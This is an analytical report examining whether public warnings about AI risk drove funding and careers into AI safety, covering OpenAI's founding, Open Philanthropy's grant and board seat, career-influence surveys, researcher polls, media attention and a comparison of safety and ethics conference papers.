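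The collected emails from 2015 confirm that Musk and Altman worried about Google, but they don't mention Page, and they show Altman proposing the lab. Musk also had a strong interest in presenting OpenAI as a safety project, because he was suing it for abandoning its non-profit mission. OpenAI's lawyer said Musk had known early on about plans for a for-profit arm, and called his change of position "a tale of two Elons," according to Courthouse News. Musk conceded that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit, Axios reported in *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The jury found that he had sued too late and never ruled on the merits, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

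The first wave of warnings is more likely to have persuaded Altman than Musk, who was one of the people giving them. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* wrote that both men had read *Superintelligence* and had met Bostrom at least once in 2015. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that the book that changed Karnofsky's mind about funding safety research also reached the people who decided to build a rival to Google.

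### A safety donor on OpenAI's board

In 2017, after OpenAI asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a much larger grant of $30 million in general support, along with a board seat for Karnofsky. He and another director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) acknowledges that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI. But the staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over what happened than any group that only studied the risks.

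Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage research on alignment. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because keeping some breakthroughs secret might be safer. By 2017, Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement.

OpenAI's staff reviewed this explanation before publication. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. A year earlier, Karnofsky had acknowledged a risk that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community were reinforcing his views in an "echo chamber."

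Critics objected at once to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money wasn't significant to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting recognition as a safety venture instead. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right about the recognition, the grant may also have encouraged people who wanted to make AI safe to take jobs at OpenAI.

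It is harder to say whether the money sped up AI. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had gone through old correspondence and talked to Karnofsky thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have sought new investors and created its for-profit arm sooner. Another participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of being a breakthrough. With those made-up odds, $30 million gives a lab with no other money a 26 percent chance of at least one breakthrough. For a lab that can already afford 200 draws, the same $30 million raises the chance only from 87 to 90 percent. OpenAI's backers had promised $1 billion, so if they meant to pay, the grant probably had little effect on the pace of AI. A third view was that investors also fund a good story and modest milestones,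 in which case OpenAI would have survived without a breakthrough.

### Anthropic and other departures

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In 2021 he and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with several former colleagues to study AI safety while building advanced models. Much like Altman in 2015, its leaders argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, people who take the danger seriously should be among those who build it. They have explained their departure mainly while running a competing company, so their account deserves more caution than emails written before a company existed.

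Dario Amodei knew about AI safety before the first wave of public warnings. Coefficient Giving records that he joined Karnofsky and Steinhardt in 2013 for a meeting with MIRI about its strategy, a year before Musk's tweet about nuclear weapons. The warnings may have made it easier for him to find colleagues and investors who already understood the concern, but his interest came from the earlier, private discussion.

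Others made similar moves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month after he left. Yoshua Bengio, whom OpenAI listed as an adviser at its launch, later started LawZero.

Bengio favors groups like LawZero partly because they have no shareholders. OpenAI's founders made almost the same promise in 2015, saying that freedom from "a need to generate financial return" would let them focus on benefiting humanity. Within a few years they created a for-profit arm. Non-profit status alone is therefore weak evidence about what LawZero will be doing in 2035.

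### Gain or loss for safety

If OpenAI's founding counts as a response to the first wave, that wave moved far more money than appears in the grant records. The $1 billion OpenAI's backers announced was about 140 times the first round of FLI's grants. But most of the money OpenAI did spend went into making AI more capable, and many people who worry about AI think the company did more harm than good.

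Their main argument is that a new competitor makes everyone hurry, and each lab can point to the others as a reason not to slow down. Musk's emails fit this description well. Eighteen months after calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, he was demanding that his own lab produce something significant within six to nine months.

OpenAI's openness also drew an early complaint. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published emails, warned Musk that releasing AI research freely could "increase the risk to the world." If AI improved very suddenly and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, the correspondent argued, open publication would help someone unscrupulous. Sutskever answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. It was "totally OK to not share the science," he wrote, though sharing was the right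 strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. Readers of the launch statement would not have guessed that the founders saw openness as temporary.

Founders and their funders reply that somebody would have built the technology anyway, and that safety researchers need to be where it is built. Open Philanthropy argued in 2017 that leading labs would be essential for doing technical safety work, making it respectable and shaping policy. Berger's explanation of the 2025 increase partly supports this view. If safety research had to wait for capable models, the companies that built them also made much of the research possible. But safety researchers need access to a powerful model, not necessarily a job at the company that trains it. Redwood and Britain's institute study models that other people built.

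The disagreement is about how much these companies sped up AI and how much safety research they added. In a hypothetical example, dangerous AI is ten years away and the world does one unit of safety research a year, for ten units in all. A new company doubles the yearly research but also makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. If it arrives in six years, the world will have done twelve units by then, which is a gain, but if it arrives in four, the world will have done only eight. This calculation treats every year's research as equally useful. The companies look better if researchers learn more from working on more advanced models, and worse if institutions and laws need time to adapt.

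Nobody has measured either quantity well. ChatGPT and GPT-4 clearly raised the pace by making other companies hurry to release their own products. But Google had DeepMind, and Facebook was already offering researchers more than $1 million a year in 2015, so advanced AI would have come later without OpenAI. At least in his emails, Altman assumed without argument that nobody could stop it, and he helped make that true by founding another lab.

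A careful count of safety funding would include only the people and money a company devotes to safety, such as the company teams in the 2025 headcount, and not its general budget. The speeding-up of AI development would be counted separately, as a possible harm of the same warnings. Only part of that harm would be due to the warnings, because the founders also feared that one company would control the technology, and they could have had that fear about Google even if Hawking and Bostrom had written nothing.

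### The people who weren't persuaded

Accounts like Karnofsky's overrepresent people who changed their minds, because those who hear a warning and carry on as before seldom write essays about it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook is an exception. He had more money than almost anyone who funded AI safety, and he had clearly heard the warnings. In early 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that an AI catastrophe seemed much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. Musk replied, in a message he sent to an aide to pass to a journalist, that powerful technologies always bring both benefits and harms, and that this was why he had created OpenAI. The exchange did not make either man more cautious about building AI.

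That spring, Karnofsky and his colleagues looked for skeptics among AI researchers, requesting 35 conversations and getting 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, and the researchers' general approval encouraged Open Philanthropy slightly. But most of those who talked had spent little time on the subject, and a few prominent researchers who the team thought might be highly skeptical declined to talk.

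Other refusals may have left no record. In June 2015, Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were Altman's first choices to help govern the new lab, but OpenAI named none of them among its donors or leaders that December. Altman may never have asked them, or they may have been too busy. If any of them refused because they thought the lab was unnecessary or dangerous, the published emails from that year don't include the reply.

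## Surveys of people who entered the field

Karnofsky and Altman left unusually full records of their reasons, but most people who work on AI safety never published theirs. In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed several hundred of these people, along with others in neighboring fields. Some said that books warning about AI had helped persuade them, but more credited student groups, careers advice and people they knew. Open letters and celebrity statements weren't among the leading influences. Among AI researchers in general, support for safety research grew between 2016 and 2022, then stayed level through the warnings of 2023.

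### Whom Open Philanthropy asked

In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy's Eli Rose and Claire Zabel invited 242 people to complete a questionnaire about what had shaped their careers. They offered $200 for it, and 217 people replied. Open Philanthropy guessed that a typical respondent needed about three hours.

The respondents were doing, or considering, what Open Philanthropy called "longtermist priority work," which mostly meant work on AI risk, biosecurity or building up effective altruism. The results therefore describe a wider group than AI safety researchers. Advisers in each field recommended people whose careers they considered especially valuable and whom they had become aware of since mid-2017. Some of these advisers worked at organizations that the respondents later rated. According to Open Philanthropy, 61 percent of the respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15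 universities.

Rose estimated in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influences respondents described date from 2015 to 2018, which makes the survey well suited to testing the first wave of warnings. The median respondent first encountered effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, the year of FLI's open letter. This isn't evidence that the letter brought people in. The survey looked for people whom advisers had noticed since 2017, and people took two to four years to be noticed, so the median would probably have been close to 2015 even without the letter.

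### Four ways of asking what mattered

From the answers, Open Philanthropy built four measures of influence.

| Measure | What respondents did | Did they see a list? |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Named the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do | No |
| Mentions | Described their influences freely, and Rose counted how many people mentioned each one | No |
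| Impact points | Rated 34 organizations, written works and meeting places | Yes |
| Top influences | Chose the three items on that list that had helped them most | Yes |

Impact points are the most elaborate of these. An item received 1 point if it had "slightly helped" a respondent to do good, 3 if it had "helped" and 10 if it had "helped a lot". The same amounts were subtracted for the three matching grades of hindrance. If someone chose two ratings for one item, Rose averaged them.

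Suppose three people rate a book and a careers charity. The book helped the first person a lot and the second slightly. The third thinks it slightly hindered them in one way and helped in another. All three think the charity helped.

Book: 10 + 1 + (−1 + 3)/2 = 12

Charity: 3 + 3 + 3 = 9

The book scores higher because of one enthusiastic reader. If "helped a lot" were worth 5 points, the charity would score 9 and the book 7. Rose accepted that readers might reasonably choose other point values.

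Open Philanthropy also weighted each respondent's answers by its advisers' guess of how much good that person's career would do. If the book's enthusiastic reader had a weight of 10 and the other two had weights of 50, the charity would lead by 330 to 200. The weights made the biggest difference for OpenAI, which did much better in the weighted results because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

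Showing people a list changed their answers too. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unaided. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's high scores, partly because respondents knew who was asking. Rose also closely checked the answers of 50 respondents. About a fifth of them had named one organization or work as a top factor, but later put a different one from the list ahead of it. Some people may have been answering an easier question, about which organizations they liked.

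### How a book that warned compares

On the list of 34 items, organizations received 60 to 70 percent of the credit, written works 20 to 30 percent, and groups and forums 10 to 20 percent. The measure based on top factors also counts direct contact with particular people, such as a friend or adviser. On that measure, organizations received roughly 40 percent, specific people 30 percent, written works 15 percent, and groups and forums 10 percent.

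Those last percentages cover only the answers that fit one of the four categories. Respondents named 867 top factors in all, and about 62 percent fit none of the four, such as a supportive family or an open-minded temperament. Written works of every kind therefore account for only about 6 percent of all the factors named.

Bostrom did very well within that small share, and his works were among the seven influences that scored highly across several measures. The others were the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, FHI, and the writings of the philosopher Peter Singer and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. So one author's writing could matter as much to these respondents as a whole organization. The score for Bostrom's works understates his total influence because FHI was his institute.

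Not all of this credit belongs to the warnings of 2014, because the survey grouped all of Bostrom's works together, including those he wrote long before *Superintelligence*. A book also has hundreds of pages for its argument, so its success is weak evidence of what a tweet or a four-paragraph letter can do.

The book also seems to have influenced mainly people who already knew about the subject. Open Philanthropy reported that about 36 percent of respondents first encountered the ideas at least partly through someone they knew. About 4 percent first encountered them in a class at school or university, and fewer did through Bostrom. Some of his argument reached people secondhand, through a popular post on superintelligence on the blog Wait But Why.

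### Whether the letters were on the list

Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure because it worried that publishing low scores would unfairly damage reputations. FLI or its letter could therefore have been on the list and scored badly. But the list consisted of organizations, pieces of content and meeting places in or near effective altruism, a description that doesn't fit an interview with Hawking and fits an open letter only loosely.

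The questions without a list are a fairer test. Rose and Zabel told respondents to think as widely as possible and not to limit themselves to effective altruism. If the 2015 letter had been decisive for many of them, it should have appeared in their answers. Rose looked for influences in or near the movement that the list had missed but many people named, and found none. Wait But Why came closest, but it was important to only a few respondents.

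Self-reports can still miss a warning that worked indirectly. People easily remember the friend who lent them a book, but they may never have known which headline led the friend to buy it. If the letter persuaded the friend, respondents would credit only the friend. Memory is also unreliable. Open Philanthropy warned that respondents might imagine their younger selves as more sympathetic to their present beliefs than they were, and the median respondent was looking back about five years.

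The survey consists mainly of success stories, which Rose considered a big limitation. Somebody who heard Musk talk about AI in 2014, thought it sounded like science fiction and avoided the subject for years was unlikely to be invited. The survey can therefore show that a book attracted people, but not how many it put off.

The effect of Open Philanthropy's choice of respondents is easier to check, because a much larger survey that year was open to anyone in effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that people most often credited personal contacts, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups, so the importance of personal contact isn't just a result of whom Open Philanthropy invited. But both surveys reached people through effective altruism, while most recent safety papers at the main conferences have no visible link to the field's organizations and donors.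 Both surveys could easily have missed a professor who took up the subject after signing an open letter.

### The 2023 follow-up

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. Asya, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds training and recruitment, gives the results for the question about top factors in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

| Influence | Share who named it in their top four |
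|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| The philosopher William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| The philosopher Toby Ord's writing | 4% |
| FHI | 3% |
| MATS | 2% |

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord have all written at length about how humanity might destroy itself. Together they received 61 mentions, so at most 19 percent of respondents named any of them, compared with 25 percent for university groups alone. Even 19 percent is a generous estimate of the effect of warnings, because some people came to AI safety through Yudkowsky's popular Harry Potter novel about clear thinking.

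The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, between the first and second waves of warnings, so it can't show whether the pause letter or the extinction statement recruited anyone. It does show that student groups and careers advisers kept recruiting people when no famous warning was in the news. Technical organizations also began to multiply during this period.

The results may overstate the programs' influence. Sixty percent of respondents named something that Asya's team was funding, and Asya uses this to argue that more people should do such work. But the team found some respondents through the same kinds of programs, and respondents knew that a funder was asking. Asya acknowledged these problems and said that the team tries to correct for them. People who came to the field alone, after reading a book or a news story, were probably harder to find.

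### Routes through individual careers

Longer accounts show that a book and a friend can both influence the same person. Marius Hobbhahn told Asya that someone had handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He then studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, received a research grant in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo was founded in the year of the pause letter, but Hobbhahn's interest began eight years earlier with a book from the first wave. Counting organizations by founding date may therefore miss some effects of the 2014–2015 warnings. When Asya asked what had mattered most, though, Hobbhahn named the people who had encouraged him, the grants and MATS, without which he said Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist."

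*Superintelligence* had a more direct effect on Alex Turner, who read it in 2017 while working on a doctorate in AI and changed his research topic and supervisor to focus on safety. He was one of 11 safety researchers interviewed for Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher*. Three of them named the book as particularly important to their decision, and three named 80,000 Hours. Another of the three who named the book had planned to work in biology but moved to statistics and machine learning.

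The Wait But Why article initially drew Ondrej Bajgar into building AI, much as the first wave had drawn in OpenAI's founders. It convinced him that AI would be radically important, so he studied machine learning, though not safety in particular, and took a job with IBM's Watson group. He began to worry only later, at AI conferences, that the field was moving quickly without considering the long term, and he then joined FHI. A survey taken while he was at IBM would have counted him among the people building AI.

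A survey of letters and books would miss the influence of personal conversations. In a rare estimate of that influence, Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, said that arguing with friends at Oxford who already worried about AI may have made her take the subject seriously about six months sooner. That head start led to a summer fellowship and then to her career. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research thought he would probably not have his current job without a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's head, in a hot tub at a student retreat.

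None of the nine career summaries that Asya published mentions an open letter or a celebrity's warning. But Asya chose them to illustrate the value of programs and events, and had Anthropic's Claude write most of the summaries, so a minor influence could easily have been left out. Nonlinear's 11 researchers aren't a random sample either. They help show how influences combine, but are much less useful for estimating how common each one is.

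### People who came after 2023

There is less evidence about people who entered the field more recently. Asya's impression is that people now often encounter AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many more came through effective altruism. Public warnings could explain such a shift by making the subject widely known, but so could the spread of ChatGPT.

Some newcomers first learn about AI safety from a public warning. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes public projects such as AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how the race to build powerful AI might end badly, as "often someone's first introduction to the topic." The organization makes such material itself, including a podcast and videos, and doesn't say how many people started this way. A first introduction is only the beginning of the process. Asya thinks that after people have followed the subject online for a while, in-person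 events often make them seriously consider changing careers.

People who attend events about AI risk may need little persuading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of attendees at a public event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The differences in wording and date are hardly enough to explain a tenfold gap. Such an event is a poor way to reach the unconvinced, but it can still help by introducing worried people to one another and to employers.

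### What AI researchers think of safety research

AI Impacts, the forecasting project, has surveyed AI researchers more than once with nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Response rates were similar across most of the groups of researchers the team compared.

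Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give higher priority to research on minimizing AI's risks. AI Impacts reported a similar result for 2022. In both years, about a third wanted this research to have "much more" priority, more than twice the share in 2016.

The 2022 survey was conducted that summer, before ChatGPT, and the next one followed the pause letter and the extinction statement. Opinion therefore barely changed during the most intense period of warnings the profession had seen, and most of the growth in strong support had come earlier. The first wave of warnings may have contributed to that growth, but slowly, since the 2016 survey took place a year after the open letter and so did not measure opinion before it.

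The surveys are hard to compare across years for two reasons. First, respondents said how much priority safety research should get relative to what it already had. Safety research received more attention in late 2023 than in mid-2022, so a researcher who answered "more" both times may have been asking for a higher level the second time. Second, the surveys don't follow the same people. AI Impacts recruits recent authors, and the leading conferences grew so fast that many of those who answered in 2022 or 2023 had probably not been publishing in 2016. Newcomers could have raised support even if no established researcher changed their mind.

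### What worries them most

Supporting safety research is different from fearing extinction. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London emailed almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers, and analyzed 4,260 replies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3 percent named existential risk when asked for the single thing about AI that most worried them. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. More people were worried about hype than about existential risk.

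The 3 percent leaves out related worries. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, 2 percent advanced AI, nearly 2 percent safety in general and 1 percent human disempowerment. With the 3 percent, these add up to at most 12 percent whose main worry was close to the subject of the public warnings. The true figure is probably lower, because one answer could fall into several categories and some safety worries were vague. Even at 12 percent, most AI researchers' leading fears a year after the extinction statement were about what people would do with AI.

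O'Donovan and colleagues think their result corrects the field's focus on speculative dangers. They also criticize AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction as though they had special knowledge of the future. That is a fair objection to treating the median of 5 percent as a forecast, but the two surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, worry more about fake news because it is already happening, and want more research on both. O'Donovan's team made respondents choose one worry, and only about 5 percent of those invited completed the survey.

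O'Donovan and colleagues asked their question only once, so nobody can tell whether the warnings had raised the figure from 1 percent or left it unchanged. The results came out in March 2026, but the fieldwork had ended two years before "Pacing the Frontier" and Coxon's resignation.

Concern may be limited partly because many researchers don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew the least were the least worried. If ignorance explains the difference, short statements signed by famous people were the wrong way to persuade researchers, because they give a conclusion without the reasoning. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, which would produce the same pattern. An experiment that taught the arguments to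 randomly chosen researchers could separate these explanations.

Researchers can also favor safety research without doing any. In 2022, most already wanted it to have higher priority, two years before its share of conference papers jumped. Since stated support hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, the arrival of chatbots to experiment on is a more likely explanation for the jump than a sudden change of opinion.

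## Attention, timing and comparison groups

Chatbots and the warnings of 2023 reached researchers within months of each other, so either could explain the jump in safety papers that followed. Knowing when people paid attention to AI's dangers helps separate the two explanations, as does comparing safety with a similar field that the warnings didn't target. Attention to the dangers surged in 2023 and again in September 2026, though most coverage in 2023 was about AI itself or its more immediate harms. The best comparison series, papers on AI ethics, makes a general rise in concern about AI an unlikely cause of the jump, but it can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the chatbots.

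### Talk about AI and talk about danger

Journalists were writing much more about AI well before the first wave of warnings. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched three decades of the New York Times and paid people to label more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. AI's share of the newspaper's articles rose steeply from late 2009, more than four years before Hawking's op-ed. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

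The fear of losing control of AI also became more common, and by 2016 its share of AI articles was more than triple its 1980s level. But Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of it in 30 years, fewer than 3 for every 100 paragraphs, which is too few to show whether the fear spiked in January 2015. They counted a mention if just one of three labelers saw it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one in five mentions was a false alarm. A similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015 suggests that the fear wasn't confined to journalists.

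The language of danger became more common again after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles containing such language rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and that warning language roughly tripled. The later period includes ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them.

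Most of the new coverage wasn't about extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that the number of news articles on AI in Sweden's press rose sharply from January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Articles on short-term risks increased most and those on long-term risks only modestly, while most articles made no central argument about risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares news coverage of AI's harms in six regions. The share about existential threats was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent.

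Interest in the risk of extinction from AI also faded within months. A late-2023 analysis of Google searches found that this interest had risen sharply that spring and was already falling, while searches for AI ethics and copyright kept growing. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) described the public as having moved on and using AI to plan children's birthday parties. That description is only an impression, but it fits the search data.

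Search data can mislead, though. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on June 5, 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and fell abruptly on August 2. In the discussion *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike*, one participant suggested that a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI was the cause, but it opened on June 6, a day after the jump began. If an open letter had been published on June 4, it could have been credited with the whole jump because of its timing alone.

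General talk about AI, by contrast, had been rising among teenagers on the Reddit forum r/teenagers for over a year before Coxon resigned. Posts about AI there stayed fairly rare through the warnings of 2023 and climbed from early 2025. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) puts them at 0.43 percent of all posts in 2023–2025 and 1.08 percent in the first seven months of 2026. The share rose faster than the number of AI posts because the forum was shrinking. The number rose by about two-thirds, from roughly 260 a month to 430.

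### The surge after Coxon's resignation

Coxon's post spread quickly. On September 9, PBS News Hour reported more than 70 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported more than 110 million. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that his posts had reached over 100 million people overnight, but one person can account for several views, and many people scroll past a post without reading it. Forlini (2026) reported that the count had passed 150 million views by the afternoon of September 10.

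Other researchers had posted similar warnings to far smaller audiences. Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days, according to Lichtenberg. Coxon's warning drew roughly 25 times as many views as Leike's and 150 times as many as Sharma's, though both men had held more senior positions. A running total of views can only rise, so it shows how large the surge was but not how quickly people lost interest.

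If similar messages had such different audiences, the message can't explain the difference. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compared the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thought two events had since dried the ground by making people outside the industry think that perhaps they should care about AI: the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

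Lichtenberg added a less flattering possibility, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Luck can decide which post starts a cascade. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so 150 million views aren't evidence either way about whether Coxon was right. They may also be weak evidence of his influence. If the public was ready to be alarmed, his post may have determined only when the surge happened, and someone else's post might have set it off a few weeks later without it.

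Many people already believed the warning. YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, and 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Sixty-three percent thought it likely that people would lose control of AI, and 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

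People can agree with a pollster that AI is dangerous without treating it as a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that people rank AI low compared with other public issues. On issues that voters rank low, officials and lobbyists mostly settle policy among themselves. Coxon's post probably did more to make people treat the danger as urgent than to convince them that it existed. If so, a poll that measures only whether people believe in the danger would miss most of the effect.

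### Where before-and-after tests go wrong

The simplest way to test a warning's effect is to compare where safety money and talent went before and after it, and attribute any difference to the warning. This is fair only if nothing else that could have affected them changed in the meantime.

The test works fairly well over a few hours. At the Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after, and their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 50 to 70 percent. Little else could have changed their estimates in that time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports that 60 percent of those new to the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. So a warning can change minds, at least among newcomers who chose to come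 and hear it. But the surveys measured opinions on the day, not whether anyone later gave money or changed jobs.

Money and careers take months or years to move, and other events can affect them in the meantime. The field's spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. During that period, OpenAI launched, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. A comparison that ends in 2015 misses most of the spending from FLI's grants, while one that runs to 2017 includes that spending but also the effects of AlphaGo's win and a cryptocurrency boom that enriched MIRI's donors. No choice of dates isolates the letter's effect, so the records linking the conference to the 37 teams are better evidence than the spending totals.

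The AI safety field can grow quickly without a famous letter. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in mid-2020, founders started 23 technical safety groups in 2021 and 2022, about the same pace as in the years after the pause letter. FTX's money helped some of them in 2022, so GPT-3 doesn't explain all of this growth. But if safety groups multiply after a striking new model even without a letter, their growth after ChatGPT is weak evidence that the 2023 letters had an effect.

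The pause letter came less than four months after ChatGPT and eight days after GPT-4. Comparing the field before and after it can make the letter look powerful, irrelevant or harmful, depending on what is counted. Safety papers and applications to MATS rose steeply. New technical groups appeared at about the same rate as before. Open Philanthropy's technical grants fell, and FTX's collapse had just removed another large donor.

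A timing error of one month would be enough to mislead readers about 2026. In August, before Coxon resigned, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, about 12 times its monthly average for 2025. A chart of quarterly grants would put the commitment and the resignation in the same quarter, and many readers would assume that the resignation had prompted the commitment.

The head of that grantmaking, who had taken over about 18 months earlier, gave other reasons for the hurry. AI was improving quickly, agents had begun to write software, and AI companies' revenue was growing at an unprecedented rate. Coefficient Giving also expected many new donors, and wanted organizations to be large enough to use the new money well. The head did not cite any public warning, but did mention experts who now expect powerful AI sooner. Some of those experts may have signed a warning, so the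 warnings may have had an indirect influence. "Pacing the Frontier" could also have played a part, but it came out only four days before August.

Career moves announced in September raise the same problem. Paul Christiano said he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), published on September 10. A day later, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Benton and Josh Engels were moving into independent safety research. Benton had already left Anthropic in August, and Christiano had held one of FLI's first grants in 2015, so he was not new to safety work. Although the three moves look like quick responses to Coxon, few people arrange a new job in two days, so Coxon may have affected the timing of the announcements but not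 the decisions themselves.

There have been only three waves of warnings, and one donor has provided most of the money. Coincidences therefore can't average out, so the test would be unreliable even with more sophisticated statistics.

### Ethics papers as a comparison group

Silva counted papers on AI safety and AI ethics at ten conferences, so ethics can serve as a comparison group for safety. The ethics papers deal with harms such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy, which weren't the main subject of the famous warnings. If safety grew faster than ethics after 2023, growth in conferences or in general concern about AI can't easily explain the difference, because both fields share those influences.

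Between 2023 and 2024, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5 to 4.0 percent. Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent from 2020 to 2025, by Silva's account, although the counts for 2020 work out at 4.6 percent. The comparison is then a subtraction:

extra growth in safety = change in safety's share − change in ethics' share

If ethics' share didn't change in 2024, safety's share grew by 2.5 points more than ethics' did. If ethics instead rose from the bottom of its range to the top that year, from 5 to 7 percent, safety still grew by half a point more. Growth rates are a fairer comparison because ethics started out so much larger. Safety's share grew 2.7-fold, almost twice the 1.4-fold growth that ethics would have had under this least favorable assumption.

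Over the whole period the gap is much wider.

| Papers at the ten conferences | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold |
| AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8-fold |
| AI safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold |

Ethics research grew only a little faster than the conferences did. If AI researchers had simply become more worried about every kind of harm from AI, ethics research should have surged too.

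This comparison does not rule out chatbots as an explanation. They made new experiments possible for safety researchers, whereas ethics researchers already had plenty of systems to study, such as face recognition and the software that hospitals use to refer patients. Chatbots could therefore have increased safety research far more than ethics research, even if nobody had signed a public warning. The mix of safety papers also supports this explanation, since the topics closest to the warnings, such as loss of control and biological weapons, remained tiny.

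The subtraction also assumes that the two shares would have moved alike without the warnings, but they hadn't moved alike before. Safety's share tripled between 2020 and 2023, and at that pace it would have reached about 2.2 percent in 2024. The warnings and the chatbots together would then account for the remaining 1.8 percentage points or so, which is about 270 papers.

Some papers could also have moved from the ethics group to the safety group. Silva classed papers on social bias in chatbots as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem, for example by testing a model's guardrails. A researcher who presented the same work in safety terms would have lowered the ethics count and raised the safety count.

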